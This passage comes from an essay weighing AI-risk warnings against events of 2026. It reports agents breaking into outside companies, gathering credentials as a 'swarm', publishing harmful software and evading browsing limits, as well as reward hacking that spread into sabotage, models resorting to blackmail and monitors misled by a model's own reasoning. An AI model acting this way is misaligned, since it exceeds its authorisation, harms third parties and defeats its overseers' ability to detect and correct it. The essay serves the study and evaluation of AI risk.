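The agents' written reasoning bears directly on the argument between Barnett and MIRI. One agent wrote that its attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then continued in order to get the solution. Another hesitated for the same reason, but went ahead after a third agent posted a message telling it to go. Both agents could predict what their makers would think, but this did not stop them. Bensinger's title described this gap between understanding what people want and acting on it.

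But other agents did stop. One that found the message board wrote that the activity there was "clearly unethical" and refused to join. A few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The same training had produced some agents that cared enough to refuse and others that didn't. Bostrom's machine with the electrodes, by contrast, does not care at all. The early texts contain little about such mixtures of agents.

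Barnett's suggestion that developers use models that can recognise wrongdoing to watch other models also got a test of sorts. OpenAI ran its monitors over the records afterwards and found that they were very good at flagging the agents' behaviour. If the monitors had been running at the time, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's result with its own incidents that year was less encouraging.

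### Anthropic changes its verdict

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also got into outside companies' systems during security tests. It reported three incidents and later found a fourth. In each, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and Claude could reach the real internet. Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model faults, because Claude had kept describing the internet as simulated.

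Anthropic changed its mind within six weeks. In an assessment published on 9 September, it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

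The new verdict rests on experiments in which researchers took the record of the worst incident, where Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and restarted the model from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but did much the same things. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to say that the environment looked real.

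The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its environment was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

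Better evidence about the same events had reversed the verdict, but not all commentators accepted the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written after the September assessment, still concluded that the environment had misled the model by accident "and the model believed it". That is true of how the incidents began, but it doesn't fit the experiments on Mythos 5, where better evidence that the situation was real made little difference.

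In October, Anthropic reported more cases, drawn from a wider range of tests and from its own staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data protected by a fee or an access code, and getting around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their effects minimal.

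Both companies were reporting on themselves. They have reasons to play incidents down and might also have reasons to exaggerate them, since a dangerous model sounds powerful. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own report, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for a similar inquiry. Anthropic's reporting is also somewhat more credible because the September assessment made its models look worse than its July statement had.

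### Bad tests, eager models or unintended goals

Poor test design explains much of this behavior. All four of Anthropic's security incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner. ABC News notes that some observers pointed to the guardrails that people had disabled. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold.

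That is a large reduction, but the number of breakouts that remain depends on how often people run the models. If an unprotected model broke out in 2 percent of runs, a hundredfold improvement would still leave 0.02 percent, or 200 in every million. The October cases also count against the view that models misbehave only in bad tests. According to a Korean summary for software developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the cases that Anthropic described in detail happened during tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, where nobody had asked for an attack. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but people often give unclear instructions.

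A better explanation for most of the cases is that the models pushed too hard to finish their tasks. Anthropic calls this persistence, meaning that a model works around a limit when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation well. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others.

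Over-eagerness to pass a test is close to the mechanism Omohundro described, so it can't also be evidence against him. People often offer it as a reassuring alternative to the old warnings because it doesn't involve plotting. But Omohundro argued that a harmless goal, such as a robot's goal of playing chess, is enough to make a system dangerous if the system pursues it hard and nothing else restrains it. One of his examples was breaking into other people's machines.

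Anthropic found no sign in its security incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between copies of Claude, or attempts to escape oversight. This counts against darker versions of the warning, in which systems have lasting aims of their own that they hide from their makers. OpenAI's case is less clear. Some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access for the group, which they called a "swarm". This looks like the resource gathering Omohundro described, although the agents got in one another's way and their efforts did not improve their scores.

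Experiments provide better evidence of unintended goals. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. Narrow cheating had spread into general bad behaviour, much as the claim about unintended goals predicts. The spread largely disappeared when the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable there, so the effect is apparently not hard to prevent once developers know about it.

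In other tests, Anthropic has found models acting on motives that conflict with a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In earlier tests, some models resorted to blackmail in invented situations. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company later attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival, and said that newer models no longer resort to it.

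If that diagnosis is right, the warnings, together with a lot of science fiction, helped produce the behaviour they describe. That doesn't make the claim about unintended goals false, because nobody at Anthropic meant Claude to learn blackmail from stories. It does suggest that such a tendency can come from imitation, and not only from the logic of pursuing goals. Developers may be able to train away an imitated tendency, which would be harder if it came from pursuing goals.

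### Is it getting worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem grows with capability. Anthropic simulated the situation in which its worst incident occurred and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Biased reasoning has generally declined from one production model to the next. Anthropic thinks additional training in good conduct is responsible. These results are evidence against the claim that misbehaviour must increase as models improve.

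There are two problems with this. First, the newer models harmed their targets only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how far the 30 percent applies to the real world. Second, violations can become less frequent but more damaging. If a newer model misbehaves 30 percent of the time instead of 80, but can do three times as much harm when it does, the expected harm rises from 0.8 to 0.9 times the damage of one violation by the old model. OpenAI reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable.

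Monitors can also fail to detect bad behaviour. Anthropic ran a new monitor on the records of its incidents to check models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the worst incident because it treated the environment as simulated, based on Mythos 5's own reasoning. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Still, Barnett's judge of good and bad is less useful if it can be misled by the system it judges.

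Bostrom's book describes a scenario in which early AI systems cause accidents, developers improve them, and everybody notices that the smarter ones are safer. People then trust a system that is clever enough to behave well until it no longer has to. The falling rates that Anthropic measured are consistent with this story, so they can't refute it. But if rising rates would fit the story too, they would not have confirmed it either, and anyone who believes it needs some other reason to expect that the system will eventually turn on people.

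None of the incidents is much evidence about that, since nobody was hurt and people regained control each time. But they can still substantially raise a reader's overall estimate of the chance of disaster. A reader who gave the claims in the table probabilities of 70, 70, 50 and 20 percent, each assuming the claims above it were true, would put that chance at 4.9 percent. If the events of 2026 raise the first two probabilities to 95 percent and don't change the others, it rises to 9 percent. The reader should then be nearly twice as worried, but should still think disaster probably won't happen.

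### The competing verdicts

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and found them preoccupied with AI. Matthews worried in a Vox article that they were neglecting the world's poor for the sake of speculation. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that this criticism was a mistake. The attendees had been open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and transform society, and they were right.

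The verdict is narrower than its title suggests. Matthews says the mistake was not a failure to adopt those people's exact views of the danger, which differed anyway. Matthews now works for a foundation that those ideas have heavily influenced, so we should perhaps discount the praise a little, but naming one's own article as the error takes some honesty.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman goes further in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He asks readers to imagine one group of experts who sound reasonable and are always wrong, and another who sound insane and are always right. His main examples are Ed Zitron, whose poor record Luu had documented, for the first group and Daniel Kokotajlo for the second. Bregman argues that since the second group has been right for ten years, we should listen when it says that we are heading for catastrophe.

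The comparison leaves out most of the people in the argument. Many experts, including the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, expected AI to become very capable and still think a catastrophe unlikely, and Zitron's errors are not evidence against them. Bregman also counts AI 2027 as a success because METR's November findings put AI's contribution to its own progress ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's account of AI systems betraying their makers is still mostly in the future, and Bregman grants the sceptics that the worried group's correct predictions have been about capabilities.

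Bregman's warning is conditional, and we should judge it that way. A video version ends by telling viewers to call their representatives, protest and donate. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this absurdly mild if the world is about to end, but a person who asks for laws believes that laws could help.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives almost the opposite verdict. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of the "doomer community" wrong "nearly without exception". After the summer of 2026, this is hard to defend as a judgment on all four claims in the table. It has also held up poorly as a judgment on the speed of progress. Marcus reprints a 2025 passage in which he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where language models acted without human intervention. But in the incidents that Anthropic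 investigated, Claude had worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours at a time.

Mock has a better argument about politics. The people who warned about AI tended to assume that governments would respond sensibly to a well-made case, but Mock says that officials who heard AI was a turning point in history wanted it for themselves. Marcus adds that the warnings worked as free advertising and made AI companies richer and more powerful. This may well be partly true, though neither of them shows how much slower AI would have developed without the warnings. Their argument also doesn't show that AI is safe, and Marcus himself wants much more work on safety. If the warnings made governments reckless and enriched AI companies, they increased the danger.

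Natasha Lennard, writing in The Intercept in September 2026, called the warnings a distraction. That autumn, the Belgian journalist Jan Walraven made a similar case in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat* (2026), arguing that a focus on hypothetical risks makes us lose sight of the harm AI is already doing. This claim is about attention, so it could be correct even if every warning were true. Good evidence for it would be a shift of laws, money or news coverage away from present harms as talk of catastrophe increased. The break-in at Hugging Face also blurs the line between hypothetical risks and present harms, since it was a small, real example of the hypothetical risk.

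In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and directs his scepticism at doom. One of his targets is Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so even he thinks it probably won't happen.

### From progress to danger

Being right about progress makes someone more credible about danger for two separate reasons, and people tend to overrate the weaker one.

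The stronger reason applies to the many people who used to dismiss the danger because they thought very capable AI was a long way off. Suppose that in 2015 a reader gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 20 percent chance of leading to disaster if it did arrive. The overall risk was then 5 percent. If the reader now puts the chance of very capable AI at 90 percent, the risk is 18 percent, even if the reader trusts the people who issued the warnings no more than before.

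The weaker reason is that people who forecast well on one subject may forecast well on another. Suppose the reader initially thought the worried group was equally likely to have good or poor judgement, and that a group with good judgement would be right about progress 80 percent of the time and one with poor judgement 40 percent. A correct forecast then doubles the odds that the group's judgement is good, and the reader should now be 67 percent sure of it. If disaster has a 30 percent chance when a group with good judgement warns of it and 10 percent otherwise, the figure of 20 percent rises to about 23, and the overall risk rises from 18 percent to 21. The group's record has added 3 percentage points, compared with 13 from the progress itself.

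These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks the two subjects require the same skill will get a larger effect. There are reasons to doubt that they require the same skill. By Bregman's account, the successful forecasters looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed the line would continue. That was a good method for predicting capabilities, but there is no graph of AI disasters to extend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who did not foresee the progress, is sceptical even of the successful forecasts. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that people such as Kurzweil made other predictions so absurdly precise that it seemed they could not have had a sound method, and that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that would have told him what was coming.

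The stronger reason has little force for people like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. They had expected the progress all along, so another impressive model should hardly change their views.

The worried side has a better case when it relies on predictions about how AI systems would behave. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that a system with a harmless goal might break into other computers to achieve it, and in 2026 some AI systems did. His prediction doesn't match the events perfectly, because he was reasoning about machines that pursue a single goal consistently, whereas OpenAI's agents were muddled and some of them refused to take part. He also expected such machines to resist being switched off, which neither company reported in these incidents. But few people who thought the whole idea was fantasy would have expected the break-in, so it should change their views more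 than any benchmark result.

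## When is it too early to call an AI warning right or wrong?

Whether an event is enough to judge a warning depends on the claim. One break-in was enough to show that AI agents can attack a company nobody told them to attack. It is much weaker evidence that AI will one day escape human control for good, so a verdict on that warning is still premature.

A verdict is premature when the evidence so far would look much the same whether the claim were true or false. Five questions help a judge find out:

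1. Is the claim specific enough to fail?
2. How much of its probability should have shown itself by now?
3. Did its conditions hold, including that nobody acted on the warning?
4. Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?
5. Did anybody measure the effect at the level the claim concerns?

### Why each question matters

A claim that fits every outcome can't turn out wrong, so nobody deserves credit when it turns out right. The philosopher Karl Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend the light of distant stars, and astronomers could check the figure during the eclipse of 1919. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he complained that psychoanalysis could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dives in to save it. A warning about AI has the same fault if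 its supporters treat a model's misbehavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as proof that the model is cunning.

It can be too early to judge even a specific claim. Suppose a forecaster gives some harm a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050: 15 points by the end of 2030, 25 more by the end of 2040 and the last 20 after that. If the harm hasn't happened by the end of 2030, it is too early to call the warning refuted, because only a quarter of the forecast's probability covered that period. The forecaster should still give the harm a 53 percent chance (45 of the 85 points that remain possible). If it hasn't happened by the end of 2040 either, that chance falls to 33 percent, and a forecaster who still says 60 percent is ignoring evidence.

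A warning can sometimes be judged long before the date it names. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and contrast it with a forecast of nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to settle. They think a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals is more like the asteroid, because research might show that the risk is zero. If they are right, studying how training shapes a model's goals could let us judge the warning sooner than waiting would.

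A warning's conditions matter because, if people act on the warning, it may never be tested. Dario Amodei's warning about biological attacks applied only if developers didn't add suitable safeguards, and some have added them. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If safeguards on closed models have prevented an attack, that protection should weaken within months of each advance, as open-weight models catch up. A long period without an attack after that would count somewhat against the warning.

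Evidence barely separates a true claim from a false one when its likelihood ratio is close to 1 to 1. Safety tests are losing value for this reason. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 50 percent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 1 in favour of safety. If the unsafe model learns to recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio falls below 1.1 to 1.

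The level of measurement also matters, as it did in the studies of social media feeds and of young workers' jobs. Testing a claim about how common AI misuse is requires a rate, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, takes its cases from news reports. A rise in the count could therefore reflect more misuse or more news coverage of it.

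### "Can happen" and "will happen some day"

Popper noticed that evidence can prove some claims but never refute them. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to find one here doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. The claim "all swans are white" is the reverse, since one black swan refutes it and no number of white ones can prove it. *Karl Popper summoning demons*, a forum discussion, quotes a stranger example of his, the theory that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. Finding the couplets would prove the theory, but nobody could refute it by trying every sequence.

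A single clear case proves a warning that something "can happen" or "will happen some day", and refutes the sceptic's claim that it never will. But if neither side gives a date, no quiet period, however long, can refute "some day" or prove "never".

An undated warning can be proved right but never conclusively wrong, which distorts any count of settled verdicts. Suppose 100 people issue undated warnings, and ten of the harms happen within fifty years. The record then contains ten warnings proved right, none proved wrong and 90 unresolved, and a reader who counts only the settled ones will think that warnings always come true. A verdict of "wrong" on an undated warning is therefore always provisional, whereas a verdict of "right" should last unless somebody finds a mistake in the evidence.

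A prediction with a date can be proved wrong. "This will happen by 2030" is false if it hasn't happened by 1 January 2031. When the claim is only that something can happen, the lack of an example is stronger evidence against it if people have tried to produce one. If a hundred skilled teams had tried and failed to make a model do something, it would be reasonable to conclude for now that it can't, though one success would overturn that conclusion.

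People also treat proof that something can happen as proof that it will. A case proves only that something can happen under similar conditions. OpenAI's agents broke out while running without some of the usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't prove that a model with all of them can do the same, or show how often any model will.

### Four claims put to the test

The table applies the five questions to four claims, as things stood in December 2026.

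| Question | AI research will speed itself up | Chatbots can shift voters | Models will evade restrictions | Advanced AI will cause human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to fail? | Only with a stated speed and date | Yes, for a stated model and audience | Only with a stated rate and date | Not without a date |
| How much was due by now? | Most of it for some speed-up, little for an explosion | All of it, since capable chatbots exist | Much of it, since agents now work alone for hours | Very little |
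| Did its conditions hold? | Yes so far, with no long deliberate slowdown | Yes, in experiments where people talked to the chatbot | Mostly, though some tests were badly set up | No, since nobody has built a system that surpasses people at everything |
| Would the evidence look different if it were false? | Partly, since more computing power also raises the pace | Yes, since control groups would have moved as much | Yes, since models would have stopped at the limits | Hardly, since both sides expected people to be alive today |
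| Measured at the right level? | Partly, since the best data come from one company | Yes for individuals, no for elections | Yes for particular models, no for models in general | No, since tests cover single systems |
| Verdict | Right about a speed-up, too early on an explosion | Right | Right about some models, too early on whether it gets worse | Too early either way |

The verdict on chatbots is the most secure because the claim is the most modest. If the claim were that chatbots will decide elections, the answers to most of the questions would give much weaker support for a verdict.

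The judgment that it is too early to call a warning right or wrong can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. By November METR was estimating how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

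If AI did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to confirm that the warning was right. A useful verdict therefore has to rely on early signs and on research into the steps that would lead to extinction.

### A scorecard with four verdicts left open

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Two years later, a reader reviewed eight of its main predictions and judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

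The two predictions that were too early to grade were an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence that brings a decisive advantage in the 2030s. Hardly any of the probability assigned to them was for dates before mid-2026. The open predictions were AI that does a researcher's work by 2027 and a formal American government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. Both already had some evidence in their favour, but neither had reached its deadline.

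The grader also wrote down in advance what would change each verdict. Aschenbrenner had expected open-source models to fade while secret methods kept American companies ahead. The grader marked this prediction wrong because the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading closed ones and were much cheaper. The grader would reopen that verdict if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This is a good condition because anybody can check it and a single disappointing open model wouldn't meet it.

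A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly expected the leaders to keep their advantage. The two had been arguing about different claims, and in reply the grader separated the claim that open models would fade, which was false, from the claim that closed models would have a lasting advantage, which was debatable.

The scorecard has weaknesses. The grader marked the prediction that models would outpace college graduates as on track largely because of benchmark scores, such as about 83 percent on a test of knowledge work, but a test of set tasks doesn't measure whole jobs. Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting, and the grader runs a website that promotes the results, so somebody else should grade the same list. The grader also admits that concrete predictions are the easiest to mark, so the scorecard may leave out strategic predictions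 that matter more.

### Does "too early" make warnings impossible to refute?

Someone who always answers "too early" can protect any warning from ever being judged wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI trained by present methods will have alien goals and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. The three critics work at Mechanize, an AI company that has been the target of such warnings, so they have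 a stake in the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite present systems, including models that blackmail people, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are human rather than alien. If human and alien goals would both produce such behaviour, we can't use it to work out which kind a model has, so it doesn't support the reassuring theory either. Where both sides expect the same behaviour until AI becomes very powerful, good behaviour now does little to show which side is right about what happens after that.

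The two sides do disagree about something that people can observe sooner. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, giving developers time to notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a method that works on weak systems will have to work the first time it is used on one that could kill everyone. How quickly developers notice and fix failures as systems get stronger is therefore relevant to this disagreement. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the break-in, which is discouraging.

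In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a general defence of patience, arguing that we should judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a core that its supporters refuse to give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. All programmes have failures. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, could not properly explain even the moon's motion when he published it.

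Lakatos thought new research programmes might need decades to develop, and that they should be judged by whether they predict surprising facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time after both men were dead. Lakatos called a programme that only explains events afterwards "degenerating". He thought its supporters may honestly stay with it, but must keep its failures on public record.

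His friend Paul Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this standard has practical force only with a time limit, because without one nobody knows when to apply it. But he also asked why supporters who may wait until the limit should not "wait a little longer", since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* reports that Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anybody to abandon them. His appraisals therefore have no consequences for what scientists should do, and the encyclopedia considers this problem still open. It also describes a case that shows how risky even a patient verdict can be. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary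 ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that younger generations scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Forecasters can give Feyerabend a better answer if they publish how their probability is spread over time. A forecaster who gave a harm a 60 percent chance by 2050 can always wait a little longer, but must lower that figure after each decade without the harm, by an amount anyone can calculate in advance. Forecasters could keep the early reductions small by putting nearly all the probability in the distant future, but then they couldn't also say that the next five years are the dangerous ones.

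Forecasters may also revise their account after a prediction fails, provided the revision leads to a new prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper thought this kind of revision was legitimate, unlike an excuse that predicts nothing further. Someone who blames a missed AI forecast on a chip shortage should likewise predict how fast AI will progress once the shortage ends.

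The prediction that AI systems would break into other machines to reach harmless goals is a success by Lakatos's standard, because it surprised most people and partly came true. The claim about extinction has no comparable success, since people who reject it could also have expected the break-in.

### Acting before the verdict

Governments often have to decide how to respond to a warning about AI before anyone can soundly judge it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

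Acting on a warning can be justified at a much lower probability than calling it right. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $200 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the disaster is more than 0.5 percent likely. At 1 percent, it is therefore worth buying even though everybody should expect the warning to turn out wrong.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards, but nobody has a set of similar cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe. The estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it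 would also concentrate power, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more.

They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. They call this approach resilience, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts it with "the false comfort of prediction".

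This is persuasive for measures with few drawbacks, but governments still have to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition, including through open models, and they admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Anyone who takes that advice is assuming that such a system is unlikely or a long way off. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the two camps to keep disagreeing whatever the evidence shows, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison to the asteroid.

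Restrictions on what companies may release are the hardest case. The writer Derek Thompson has argued that AI's dangers justify them. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also think restricting AI would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most.

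Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. They also concede that governments have done little so far to build resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate. A government that neither restricts dangerous models nor prepares for them is betting that the warnings are wrong. Because verdicts can reverse, governments have good reason to choose measures they can tighten or undo as evidence arrives, and to state in advance what evidence would make them do so.

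People who disagree about the danger can still agree to collect that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, calls for more transparency and reporting from the leading developers. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to consider how any AI policy will affect what people can learn about the risks. For example, if companies reported both how often their models ran and how often the models broke the rules, people judging the warnings could calculate the rate of violations and see whether it was rising.
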